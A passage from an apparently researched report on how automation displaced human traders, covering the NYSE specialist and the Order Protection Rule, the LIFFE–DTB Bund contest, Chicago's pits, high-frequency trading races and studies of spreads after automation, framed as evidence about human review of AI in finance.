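These explanations can be combined, but they lead to different expectations about the history of finance, listed in the table. Some entries are inferences, because few of the people who hold these views have written specifically about human review in finance.

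| Question | If competition decides | If rules decide | If judgment moves | If organizations set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the law neutral? | Largely. People lost ground even where the rules stayed the same. | No. People lost ground mainly after rules changed. | Not necessarily, but the kind of task mattered more. | Often not. Liability and licensing delayed the change. |
| Did people lose on quality, or only on cost and speed? | Any of these was enough if customers cared about it. | They lost on whatever the rules rewarded. | They lost ordinary tasks, sometimes on cost alone, and remained better at unusual ones. | Firms waited for proof of quality where mistakes were serious. |
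| Does better prediction require removing people? | Yes, once their corrections no longer cover the cost and delay. | Only if the rules make it profitable. | No. People take the hard cases and design the models. | No. More of their work becomes control of the software. |
| Does voluntary review survive anywhere? | Mainly where margins are wide or rivals are few. | Yes, where liability makes it worth paying for. | Yes, for difficult cases. | Yes, often for years, and longest where trust matters. |
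| Does finance resemble other fields? | Yes, where customers can easily compare price, speed or accuracy. | Only fields with similar rules. | Yes, where ordinary and unusual cases are as easy to separate. | Less so where mistakes are harder to measure or reverse. |

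## Did rules or rivals end the New York Stock Exchange specialist?

In 1990, specialists and floor brokers accounted for most of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but by the middle of 2007 their share was less than a tenth. In 2008 the exchange replaced the specialist with the designated market maker, who still has to quote prices but no longer sees incoming orders before everyone else. No regulator ordered the exchange to automate, but the rules that had long kept orders coming to specialists disappeared between 1980 and 2007. If the floor lost its business only because those rules disappeared, its decline is poor evidence of what competition does under neutral law.

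Congress had already made it a goal in 1975 to give investors' orders an opportunity to meet without a dealer, provided this was efficient and investors still got the best available terms. This was one of five objectives Congress set for a national market system, which the SEC (2010) lists in a review of the stock market. Specialists were dealers when they traded for their own accounts. According to a speech published by Mondo Visione, the lawmakers who settled the final text also wrote that they wanted the system to develop through competition as unnecessary restrictions disappeared. Congress left the methods to the SEC, and trading in New York stayed mainly manual for another three decades.

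### What sheltered the floor

The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 390 barred member firms from dealing in listed shares away from an exchange. Suppose one customer of a large brokerage firm wanted to sell 1,000 shares of an old industrial company and another wanted to buy them. Without the rule, the firm could have matched the two orders in its own office, or bought the shares itself and resold them. Rule 390 made it send the orders to an exchange, usually to the specialist's post in New York.

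In 1980 the SEC freed newly listed companies from the exchange's exclusive-trading rule, and in 2000 the exchange dropped the rest of the rule under SEC pressure. In *The Hybrid Market*, Pastina and Labovitz (2017), both former officials of the exchange, count the end of such rules among the changes that forced it to adapt. The repeal opened the way for rivals, but trading did not quickly move to them. The exchange still handled almost four fifths of the trading in its listed shares in January 2005.

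Wide price steps protected the specialist's income. Until 1997, most US shares traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar, so the bid and the ask could not be less than 12.5 cents apart. A rival willing to accept a spread of 5 cents could not offer it. The exchange moved to sixteenths in 1997. In 2000 the SEC ordered markets to adopt cents, and they finished the change, known as decimalization, in 2001.

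The table shows what a specialist earned by buying 1,000 shares at the bid and selling them at an ask one step higher.

| Smallest price step | Spread per share | Income on 1,000 shares | Shares needed to earn $125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | $0.125 | $125.00 | 1,000 |
| One sixteenth | $0.0625 | $62.50 | 2,000 |
| One cent | $0.01 | $10.00 | 12,500 |

Income per share fell by 92% from the first row to the last. The typical fall was smaller because spreads in less actively traded shares stayed wider than a cent.

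A thin spread also leaves little to cover losses to better-informed traders. Suppose that in every 20 such round trips, a specialist earns the spread on 19 and loses $200 on the other to a better-informed customer. The specialist makes $2,175 on the 20 round trips if the spread is an eighth of a dollar, but loses $10 if it is one cent, and then has to quote a wider spread or trade less.

Decimalization helped specialists in one way, by making it cheaper to buy ahead of a waiting customer. A customer's bid had priority over a specialist's bid at the same price, so the specialist had to bid at least one price step more to buy first. On 1,000 shares, one step cost $125 when prices moved in eighths of a dollar and $10 when they moved in cents. Customers then had more reason to hide large orders, because showing them encouraged others to bid slightly more and buy first.

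The new price step applied equally to people and programs, but it affected them unequally because a specialist handled a small number of stocks, while a program could quote hundreds and be profitable earning a cent or less per share. This part of the history fits the competitive account fairly well, although regulators had kept out price competition until they changed the step.

The third shelter was a rule against trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than another exchange is showing. Exchanges that traded New York's listed shares adopted the rule in the early 1980s, under SEC oversight. The old rule protected a price even if a person had to respond before anyone could trade at it, so a fast market often had to wait for a slow one.

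Suppose an electronic market offers 1,000 shares at $50.04, available at once, while New York shows an offer at $50.03 that the specialist must handle. A buyer who goes to New York saves $10 if the offer is still there. If it has gone and the electronic price has risen to $50.06, the buyer pays $20 more than by trading immediately. With a 60% chance of getting the New York price, the buyer loses $2 on average by going there, and the chance must be above two thirds for going there to make sense. The old rule took little account of this risk and treated New York's price as the better one whether or not the buyer could count on getting it.

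### Which prices the new rule protected

In 2005 the SEC replaced the old arrangement with the Order Protection Rule, which exchanges had to follow from 2007. It was the most disputed part of Regulation NMS, a package of rules on how US stock markets connect and compete. The commissioners adopted it by three votes to two, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). The dissenters, including Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, argued that it would constrain competition and stifle innovation, according to Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026). Their objection was to having the SEC protect prices, and it didn't support manual trading.

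The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) describes which prices the rule protects. Traders must be able to trade at the price immediately and automatically, for the full number of shares displayed. The price must also be the exchange's best bid or best offer, in a standard trading quantity. The rule does not protect the exchange's next-best prices.

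An exchange that kept manual prices was therefore at a disadvantage. Its rivals could trade past a better price that a specialist was showing, but the specialist could not do the same to them. If a rival's computer offered shares at $50.03, the specialist could not normally sell at $50.04 while that cheaper offer was available.

The rule also gives no priority to the exchange that showed a price first. If New York had shown the best price for a minute and a rival had shown it for only a second, a broker could still send the order to the rival. The rule therefore did not guarantee the specialist any orders for matching the best price, and a broker choosing between equal prices could pick the faster market.

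The rule's stated purpose was to get investors to display more orders, not to remove people from the floor. The SEC thought investors would display more if other markets could not trade past their orders at worse prices. It required automatic access because, as it wrote in 2010, nearly everyone who commented thought protecting manual prices was badly out of date.

### The Hybrid Market

The exchange responded with the Hybrid Market, which it extended to almost all its stocks between October 6, 2006 and January 24, 2007. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) gives the exchange's three reasons for the change. Customers wanted a choice between the auction, which might get them a better price, and faster electronic trading. The exchange also expected trading volume to keep growing, which a more automated system could handle more efficiently.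 Finally, the Order Protection Rule would protect the exchange's prices only if traders could reach them automatically.

New York had offered some automatic trading since 2000, but within narrow limits. An investor could use it for at most 1,099 shares, had to set a price limit and mark the order specially, and had to wait 30 seconds before using it again. The order could trade only at the best displayed price. Orders to buy at the going price went to the specialist.

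Hybrid reversed this arrangement by making automatic execution the norm and raising the limit to a million shares. Suppose an investor wanted to buy 2,000 shares at the going price, but only 800 were on offer at the best price. Before Hybrid, the specialist would have handled the order and could have looked for a better price in the crowd. Under Hybrid, the computer bought the 800 shares and immediately moved to the next best prices for the rest.

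Specialists still ran the opening and closing auctions by hand. People also had a role when a stock's price moved too far too quickly, because the system then stopped automatic trading and sent orders to the auction. But just after the launch, automatic trading was available 98.9% of the time, which left about four minutes of an average trading day for the auction alone. In February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits that triggered the switch to the auction.

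Hybrid also let each specialist run a program that traded with customers' incoming orders, under rules meant to reproduce what a specialist was allowed to do by hand. A specialist firm could then keep its assigned stocks and continue trading with its own capital while its staff made fewer of the individual decisions.

Pastina, one of Hybrid's main designers, and Labovitz focus on the pressure of trading volume. The exchange had found that clerks carrying out trades averaged two keystrokes a second all day, reaching seven or eight in busy stocks. Managers had permission for a new building and considered a larger floor, but they decided that expansion would cost too much and that no clerk could ever type 20 keystrokes a second. They had also noticed that someone buying 100 shares at the advertised price usually just wanted the shares, so an auction delayed the trade for no benefit.

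Pastina and Labovitz had worked for the exchange, so they had some reason to present Hybrid as a sensible choice and not a forced one. But they also call Regulation NMS "the final blow", after the end of exclusive trading and the change to pricing in cents. The order of events fits that description. The SEC published its first draft of the regulation in February 2004, so the exchange had more than two years to prepare before it launched automatic trading on this scale.

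### When the floor lost its business

Hendershott and Moulton compile figures for the share of the exchange's trading volume that came from floor brokers and specialists. The rest came from orders that customers sent electronically.

| Period | Floor's share of the exchange's volume |
|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70% |
| 1997 | 55% |
| 1999 | About 50% |
| June 2006 | Slightly more than 20% |
| Month before a stock joined Hybrid | 15% |
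| Month after a stock joined Hybrid | 11% |
| Mid-2007 | Less than 10% |

The 15% and 11% come from a sample of 500 stocks and leave out some kinds of trade, so they don't quite match the other rows. Even so, the floor lost about 50 of the roughly 60 percentage points before Hybrid began. It had lost about 20 by 1999, before the change to cents and six years before the SEC adopted the Order Protection Rule.

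The decline became steeper in 2002. That January the exchange began selling OpenBook, a service that showed traders off the floor the list of waiting orders, updated at first every ten seconds. Until then, traders had paid floor brokers partly because people on the floor knew more about who wanted to buy and sell. OpenBook reduced that advantage, and the exchange introduced it well before the Order Protection Rule existed.

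These figures measure whose orders traded, not who carried out the trades, so they don't show that the rule hardly mattered. An order that reached New York electronically in 2003 usually still went to a specialist, who decided how to fill it. When the floor's share fell to 20%, most customers had stopped using a floor broker, but people still handled many of their orders. Hybrid ended this human handling for most trades within four months.

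The New York Stock Exchange lost more than two thirds of its share of trading in its own listed stocks even as it became about 14 times faster. According to the SEC, its share fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, the average time it took to carry out a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, but some rivals were by then responding in less than a thousandth of a second.

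Part of the explanation is that the market grew and the exchange's rivals took all of the growth. Average daily volume in New York-listed stocks rose from 2.1 billion shares in 2005 to 5.9 billion in the first ten months of 2009. Applying the exchange's market share to those totals gives it about 1.7 billion shares a day at the start and 1.5 billion at the end, a fall of only about a tenth.

The number of trades grew even faster, from 2.9 million a day to 22.1 million, as the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. That is an increase from roughly 120 trades a second across all markets to more than 900. Specialists could not have handled many of those trades one at a time. Automation was necessary to handle this volume, but it also created much of it, because traders split large orders into small pieces when computers make each piece cheap to trade.

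The exchange's parent company also did better than the floor. The company had merged with an electronic rival in 2006 and ran it as NYSE Arca. In September 2009, Arca handled 13.2% of all US share trading, against 14.7% for the older exchange. The owners could recover some of the floor's lost business through Arca, which gave them less reason to defend the specialists.

The number of specialist firms fell from more than 50 at the time of the 1987 crash to seven by 2004, which can give a misleading picture of the specialists' decline. Most of the drop came from mergers, while specialists still handled most orders. In 2004 the seven firms agreed to pay a total of more than $240 million to settle charges that their specialists had traded at customers' expense. That may have weakened their case for special treatment, though the effect would be hard to measure.

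Staff numbers would be a better guide, and the keystroke study allows a rough estimate. It counted more than 45 million keystrokes on a typical day. If each person typed two keystrokes a second for six and a half hours, there were about 960 people at keyboards, not counting the brokers who walked the floor. Hendershott and Moulton note that firms cut their floor traders when Hybrid arrived, and that the exchange closed parts of the floor and planned to close more.

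### What other rules would have done

The history of Nasdaq, the other large American stock market, suggests that human dealers would still have lost if the SEC had stopped protecting manual prices without protecting automatic ones instead. The old trade-through rule did not cover Nasdaq's shares, so a fast market there never had to wait for a slow one. According to the SEC, by 2010 trading in those shares had been highly automated and spread across many competing systems for more than a decade. New York's shares traded mainly by hand until October 2006, even though the two markets could buy the same computers and shared some of the same brokers.

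Nasdaq is an imperfect comparison. It never had a trading floor, and its dealers worked by telephone and screen, which made them easier for electronic systems to displace. The SEC also adopted rules in 1996 that made dealers show customers' better prices to the public, and it took action against dealers for anti-competitive behavior. Nasdaq is therefore evidence that dealers could lose without a rule that favored automatic prices, but not that they would have lost without any regulatory intervention.

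If the SEC had kept the old trade-through rule, the New York Stock Exchange's share would probably have fallen more slowly. In January 2005 its share was still 79.1%, even though it took ten seconds to fill a small order. Rule 390 had been gone for nearly five years by then and stocks had been priced in cents for four, so neither change had been enough to break the exchange's position. The trade-through rule was the main legal protection the exchange had left, although its reputation and long-standing links with brokers also helped to keep orders there.

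The exchange would probably have automated anyway. Its clerks were near the limit of what they could type, and many customers wanted speed. Hendershott and Moulton cite research that found a market receives more orders when its reported execution speed improves, so New York was losing business by being slow. They also find that Hybrid made trading faster but somewhat more expensive, which suggests that the exchange automated because customers and rules rewarded speed, not because machines were better in general. Pastina and Labovitz observe that every other major stock market has closed its floor, and most did so without a rule like the American one.

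On this evidence, competition and growing volume would have ended most manual trading in New York even without the Order Protection Rule, but the rule determined much of the timing. In 2010 the SEC likewise called technology a primary driver of change in the market as a whole, but described the loss of protection for manual prices as "an important impetus" for New York's move to automatic trading. The rule probably also sped up the fall in New York's market share after 2006, but new trading systems and fast trading firms were growing in the same years, so the figures do not isolate the rule's effect.

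This makes the specialist a weaker precedent for human review of AI than people often assume. The law was never neutral, protecting specialists for decades and then favoring their rivals. In the years between, when specialists were losing most of their legal protection but manual prices were still protected, human trading shrank without collapsing. A firm's human reviewers may likewise depend on a rule about something else, such as which firms may compete, and a reform not aimed at them could remove them quickly.

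### The proposal to drop the rule

The SEC's June 2026 proposal to rescind the Order Protection Rule would remove the advantage the rule gives to automatic prices. The public had until August 17 to comment (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026), and the SEC received about 1,200 comments (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026). In October, Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading, said the change would in all likelihood come in the first quarter of 2027. The rule stays in force until the SEC adopts the proposal.

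The SEC's case against the rule is mostly about brokers and exchanges, not floor traders. The SEC argues that brokers' computers can now find the best price without a rule, and that brokers have a separate duty to seek the best terms for their customers. It also blames the rule for adding to the number of exchanges. Eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, and 17 do today. A new exchange only has to display the best price in some stock to give brokers a reason to connect to it and pay for its data. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for connections and data.

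The rule harmed specialists by withdrawing protection from their prices. If the SEC is right about those incentives, the rule also harmed them by helping small electronic exchanges stay in business and compete with them.

The New York Stock Exchange supports repeal if the SEC also changes related rules on fees, market data and brokers' duties, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Rescind Trade-Through Rule Garners Strong Response From Exchanges* (2026). The NYSE complains that the rule rewards exchanges that contribute little to trading. Citadel Securities, a large electronic trading firm, wants to keep the rule, Gayed reports. In 2005 the argument was partly about whether people or computers should set prices. Twenty years later, both sides are mostly electronic businesses, arguing over costs and which of them should get the orders.

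Repealing the Order Protection Rule would remove the protection automatic prices have now, without restoring the protection manual prices once had. The law on trade-throughs would then treat the two alike for the first time since the early 1980s. If the rule were the only thing keeping human dealers out, some manual trading should return.

Specialists are unlikely to return if the SEC drops the rule, and their absence would prove little about what neutral law would have produced in 2005. Sidley points out that the connections between markets, which the SEC now cites as a reason to drop the rule, grew up partly because the rule required or encouraged them. Brokers have also spent two decades building systems that choose among automatic prices in a fraction of a second, and a specialist who reopened in 2027 would have to persuade them to wait for a person to respond.

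## Why slow traders lose to fast ones: futures pits and high-frequency trading

For eight years in the 1990s, two exchanges offered almost the same contract, the Bund future, which is an agreement to buy or sell German government bonds at a set price on a later date. At the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), traders dealt in a pit by shouting and using hand signals. Frankfurt's Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) began trading its own version by computer in November 1990. No regulator told customers which exchange to use, so the contest is a cleaner test of competition than the decline of the New York floor.

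### How London lost the Bund

LIFFE's trading floor held most of the market for most of this period. DTB's share rose above 35% in its first year, then fell back to between 25% and 30% for almost five years. It began rising again in October 1996, and LIFFE's share eventually collapsed.

| Period | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| February 1997 | 70% |
| Summer 1997 | About 70% |
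| November 1997 | About 50% |
| February 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | About 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| December 1998 | Almost none |

The February figures come from *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates* (Paterson, 1998), and those for summer 1997, March and April come from *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998). The rest come from *Elektronischer Handel versus Präsenzhandel* ("electronic trading versus floor trading") (Bessler and Book, 2002). The summer figure may be a little high, because LIFFE's share for the whole of 1997 was 59%. The Independent reported that LIFFE's traders marked the expiry of the June 1998 contract with a minute's silence.

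Lower fees can't explain the timing, because DTB had charged about DM 0.50 a contract from the start, compared with about DM 1.16 at LIFFE. The smallest possible change in the contract's price was worth DM 25, about 38 times the difference in fees. A trader who moved to Frankfurt and got a price one step worse, because fewer people were trading there, lost far more than the move saved. Nor did DTB clearly offer better prices. Six studies reviewed by Bessler and Book disagree about which market had the narrower spread, and one found that the floor tended to lead when prices were moving sharply.

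In 1996 it became easier for foreign firms to trade on DTB. The European Union's Investment Services Directive, in force from January, let a securities firm authorized in one member country trade in the others without further approval, and let exchanges place terminals abroad. In September the American futures regulator allowed DTB to put screens in the United States. DTB had 3 members in Britain at the end of 1995, 25 at the end of 1997 and 66 at the end of 1998. Williamson, in the November 1997 Bank of England article *Rationalisation of European equity and derivative exchanges*, called DTB the most successful exchange at attracting such remote members. A trading floor could accept orders from abroad, but it couldn't let a distant firm trade directly. LIFFE also had a fixed number of memberships, so a new firm had to take over a seat from one that was leaving.

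Cantillon and Yin (2008), in *Competition between Exchanges*, studied which trading firms joined each exchange and found that DTB attracted a different set of traders than LIFFE did, and that these traders helped reverse the market shares. Traders generally want to trade where many others do, so each firm that moved to Frankfurt gave the next one more reason to go. Bessler and Book's figures fit this account. Foreign members' trading on DTB grew from the second half of 1996, but British members' share of its Bund business tripled only after January 1998, when LIFFE was already in trouble.

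Bessler and Book conclude that low costs and wider access were both necessary. Book worked for DTB's parent company, but DTB was cheaper throughout the five flat years, which supports at least the claim that low costs alone were not enough. The law also mattered, though in a different way from the Order Protection Rule. The directive opened borders to both floor and screen trading, and LIFFE would have kept its business if its customers had wanted to stay.

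LIFFE was slow to respond. Euromoney's *Future exchanges sorry Liffe says DTB* blamed complacency after 16 successful years and an ownership structure that gave the exchange's members control. Until July 1998, LIFFE was planning a new trading floor that would have cost about £250 million. It then chose an electronic system for about £25 million. That spring, a LIFFE spokesperson had argued that short-term interest rate contracts, where the exchange still dominated trading, were too complex for any existing electronic system, but LIFFE moved its financial contracts to screens in 1999. In Paris, the futures exchange MATIF introduced electronic trading in April 1998 and closed its pit eight weeks later.

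The traders at DTB's terminals were people too. The Bund contest is therefore good evidence that customers abandoned face-to-face trading without a regulator ordering them to, but weaker evidence that they abandoned human judgment.

### The Chicago pits

In Chicago, CME Group owned both the trading floors and Globex, the electronic system that took most of their business. As in New York, the owners could therefore keep customers who left the floor. By February 2015, open outcry accounted for 1% of the company's futures volume, and CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York by July.

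Most pits for options on futures stayed open because traders still used them actively. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a set price, and a single future can have options at dozens of prices and expiry dates. Traders often want several options as a package, which is easier to negotiate with a person. LIFFE's argument about complexity was wrong for interest rate futures but had some merit for options.

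CME Group closed its trading pits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In May 2021, it said it would not reopen them, except for the Eurodollar options pit, which had reopened in August 2020 (CME Group, 2021). The pandemic does not explain why the other pits stayed closed.

### Why slowness costs money even when judgment is sound

Someone who trades at a screen can still be too slow. Suppose a dealer correctly values a share at $100.01, and offers to buy at $100.00 and sell at $100.02. The dealer earns a cent on each ordinary trade, the difference between the price and the share's value. Then news raises the value to $100.11. The dealer understands the news and starts to change the quotes, but a faster trader buys at $100.02 first. The dealer has sold the share for 9 cents less than it is worth, and needs nine ordinary trades to earn that back.

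The dealer judged the news correctly but lost money on an offer that was still open just after it had gone out of date, which traders call a stale quote. *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2014) cites an estimate that people take hundreds of milliseconds to react, far longer than high-frequency traders need. Losing to a faster trader in this way is adverse selection, even though that trader has no secret information and has only read the same news sooner. Market makers are exposed to it because they have to keep offers open to everyone all day, whereas an investor who plans to hold a share for ten years loses little by reading the news a second late.

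A dealer who often loses in this way has to quote a wider spread. Let *q* be the share of the dealer's trades that happen at stale prices, *J* the size of the jump in value, and *h* the distance between the share's value and each of the dealer's quotes. The dealer breaks even when

(1 − *q*)*h* = *q*(*J* − *h*)

which simplifies to *h* = *qJ*. The table applies this to jumps of 10 cents in a share worth $100.01, leaving out the dealer's wages and other costs.

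| Trades at stale prices (*q*) | Distance needed (*h*) | Dealer's quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 cent | $100.00 to $100.02 |
| 20% | 2 cents | $99.99 to $100.03 |
| 50% | 5 cents | $99.96 to $100.06 |

Suppose faster traders catch this dealer with a stale price in one trade out of five, but catch a quicker rival in only one out of ten. The rival can quote $100.00 to $100.02, while the dealer must quote $99.99 to $100.03, so ordinary customers go to the rival. The dealer's bad trades don't fall off in the same way, because when news lifts the value to $100.11, a fast trader will buy at $100.03 just as readily as at $100.02. With fewer ordinary trades, stale-price trades might become half of the dealer's total. The dealer then has to quote $99.96 to $100.06 and loses still more customers.

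The hypothetical lender that kept its underwriters lost only the applicants who gave up waiting, but a slow dealer also loses money on some of the customers who do trade with it.

### Why fast firms keep racing each other

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of exchanges keeps firms spending money on speed even when every market maker is already fast. An electronic order book processes orders one at a time, so if several firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, one of them still reaches the stale quote first and takes the whole profit.

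A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, has five equally fast firms trading one company's shares. Each day investors make 900 ordinary trades, and the share price investors should pay jumps by 10 cents 100 times. Every trade is for 1,000 shares. One firm offers to buy at a cent below the current value and sell at a cent above it, and the other four wait for a jump to make its quotes stale. Trading on a stale quote earns 9 cents a share, or $90, so the day's 100 races are worth $9,000.

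Each waiting firm wins 20 of the 100 races and makes $1,800. The quoting firm earns $9,000 from investors. It cancels its quote in time in 20 races but loses the other 80, which costs it $7,200, so it also makes $1,800. No firm would make more by changing roles, so the spread stays at two cents.

Now suppose each firm spends $1,800 a day on faster connections and the engineers to run them. All five break even, and they have spent the full $9,000 that investors paid on speed. If the firms all agreed to be half as fast, each would still win a fifth of the races while saving money. But a firm that broke the agreement could win every race and collect $9,000 a day, so each has a reason to keep spending. The hypothetical lenders dropped profitable reviewers for much the same reason.

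A sixth firm that did not invest in speed could post the same quotes, but whenever they went out of date, the faster firms would trade against them before it could update them. It would earn $9,000 from investors and lose $9,000 to faster firms, leaving nothing to pay its staff. So a slow market maker can match the going price only if it costs nothing to run.

### Measuring the races

Ordinary market data omit the losers of a race, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losers using the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, which includes failed attempts to trade or cancel. The record covered 350 of the largest British companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two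 participants went for the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and some succeeded while others failed.

The study found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later.

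Six firms won 82% of the races. The other firms did only about 20% of the buying and selling at stale prices, but they had posted 58% of the quotes that the winners traded against. Some of these other firms may also have been fast, but on balance money flowed from them to the top six, as we would expect from the stale-quote example.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17%. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes other markets resemble London.

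Making an exchange faster doesn't necessarily protect its market makers. In February 2010, the Nasdaq OMX exchanges in Denmark, Finland and Sweden cut their response time from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25. Menkveld and Zoican found that high-frequency market makers' adverse selection costs then rose from 0.0039% to about 0.025% of the value traded, and that the spread they charged rose by 32%. Menkveld and Zoican explain that, on a faster exchange, a speculator is more likely to reach a quote before an ordinary investor does. Other changes at the time may have contributed, including a new service that let traders place their computers beside the exchange's.

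By 2021, firms were measuring their advantages in millionths and billionths of a second. Since then, trading has kept moving away from the continuous order books where these races take place. The brokerage Rosenblatt put those books' share of European trading at 32% in December 2025, a record monthly low. The share recovered to 37.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026), though Cboe describes the longer trend as a decline. In the United States, off-exchange trading passed half of all share volume for the first time in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*.

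The profits from racing may still have grown, because the value of US trading rose by more than 40% that year. In London in 2015, these profits rose and fell roughly in line with trading volume. It is uncertain whether they still do, now that so much trading happens elsewhere.

### Venues that make speed matter less

A dealer can't escape the race by choosing to be slow, but an exchange can change the rules for everyone who trades on it. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, during which its computers try to predict whether a price is about to change. If a trader uses a D-Limit order, a type the SEC approved in 2020, the exchange adjusts the trader's quote when a change looks imminent, as Markets Media describes. In the stale-quote example, the exchange would raise the dealer's $100.02 offer before the faster trader's order got through. But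 if IEX's computers didn't anticipate the news, the faster trader could still buy at the old price.

IEX is still small but growing. It reported a 5.6% share of trading on US exchanges in the first half of 2025 and 8.6% in the third quarter of 2026. If about half of all trading still takes place off exchanges, the later figure is about 4% of the whole US market.

Budish and colleagues proposed a larger change, replacing the continuous order book with an auction every tenth of a second in which everyone trades at the same price. Suppose the dealer's offer at $100.02 is waiting when the value jumps to $100.11. Several fast traders want the shares, but arriving first no longer helps, so they have to outbid each other. Their bids raise the price to about $100.11, and the dealer gets close to full value without reacting.

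European traders already use something similar. In 2015, Cboe launched periodic auctions there, which collect orders for a very short, randomly varied time and then match them at one price. Some years later, Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global* put their share of European trading at 4%. According to Cboe, the share rose from 5.2% in the first quarter of 2025 to 7.9% a year later. Cboe also runs periodic auctions in the United States, where their volume more than doubled in 2025.

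This growth may not all come from a wish to escape faster traders. An operator of these auctions wrote in The Trade that they remove "the structural advantages of speed", but operators have a commercial interest in saying so. Large investors also use auctions to trade without moving the price against themselves. According to Markets Media, some market participants complained that traders were using the auctions to get around limits on dark trading, in which nobody displays orders in advance, and the European Union's markets regulator asked for evidence.

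Neither design has brought human dealers back. IEX's delay is hundreds of times shorter than a person's reaction time, so it mainly protects one computer's quotes from other computers. An auction could get a fair price even for a dealer who wasn't watching the market, as long as at least two faster traders were bidding. But it would do the same for a program that posted the same offer and cost less to run.

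## Whether markets got worse when the floor traders left

A broker's choice of the fastest market for a customer's trade is weak evidence about whether prices improved for everyone once people stopped setting them. Economists have been able to test this at the New York Stock Exchange three times: in 2003, when a computer began posting the quotes; in 2006–07, when the exchange's Hybrid system made most trades automatic; and in 2020, when the pandemic emptied the floor.

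Most of their studies measure the effective spread, which is twice the distance between the price a customer gets and the midpoint of the bid and the ask. If the bid is $49.99 and the ask is $50.01, someone who pays $50.01 faces an effective spread of 2 cents, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share's value. Some also measure noise, meaning price movements that soon reverse and so reflect no news about the company.

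### Automatic quotes in 2003

Until early 2003, specialists updated the exchange's best bid and offer by hand. The exchange then had a computer post a new quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed, starting with some stocks and adding the rest over several months. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) used this gradual rollout to isolate the effect of trading by computer programs. If spreads narrowed first in the stocks that changed first, a market-wide improvement couldn't be the reason.

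"Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?" counted electronic messages, such as new orders and cancellations, relative to trading volume, because the data didn't show which orders came from programs. It covered 943 stocks from 2001 to 2005, when messages in the largest stocks rose from about 35 a minute to about 250. Automatic quotes increased message traffic and narrowed spreads in large stocks. The spreads narrowed mainly because adverse selection fell sharply. The study found no reliable effect in smaller stocks. Investors didn't get the whole benefit, since traders who supplied the quotes earned more per trade than before, perhaps because few of them had good programs at first.

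Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) likewise found that more high-speed trading was associated with steadier short-term prices and more shares on offer in the order book. But specialists still carried out most New York trades in 2003, so that year's change is good evidence for letting a machine update the displayed price and weaker evidence for removing people from the trades themselves.

### Automatic trades in 2006–07

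Hybrid removed people from most trades. To measure the effect, Hendershott and Moulton picked 500 New York stocks at random, 50 from each tenth of the market by company size, and paired each with a Nasdaq stock of similar size and price. They compared the 20 trading days before a stock joined Hybrid with the 20 days after, and subtracted any change in the paired Nasdaq stock.

| New York stocks | Effective spread before Hybrid | Change relative to Nasdaq | Time to carry out an order |
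|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | 2.8 basis points | +0.43 | Fell from about 7 seconds to 2 |
| Largest four fifths | 5.6 basis points | +0.53 | More than halved |
| Smallest fifth | 28.6 basis points | No reliable change | Fell from 37 seconds to 16 |

An increase of 0.53 basis points adds 53 cents to the cost of buying $10,000 of shares and later selling them. Few investors would notice, but on $10 billion of trades it comes to about $265,000. The increase also lasted. Over a full year, New York's spreads fell less than those of the matched Nasdaq stocks.

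Hendershott and Moulton think the floor had kept costs down because the same people dealt with each other every day. Suppose a broker sold a specialist 10,000 shares and hid that another 200,000 were coming. The specialist would lose money as the price fell, but could offer that broker worse prices the next day. Before Hybrid, trades among people on the floor involved less adverse selection than purely electronic trades. Afterward they involved more, which suggests that cooperation on the floor had broken down.

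Hendershott and Moulton's 2007 draft was more favorable to the floor than the article they published in 2011, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*. In the draft, they found that short-term price swings grew after Hybrid, and they found no change in how accurately prices reflected information. In the published article, they concluded that prices had become less noisy, but they still found wider spreads, which they attributed to adverse selection. On the published evidence, Hybrid made prices more accurate and trading faster but slightly more expensive.

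This can be reconciled with the narrower spreads of 2003. Automatic quotes helped market makers withdraw stale prices, while automatic trades probably helped others trade at those prices before market makers could change them.

### The empty floor of 2020

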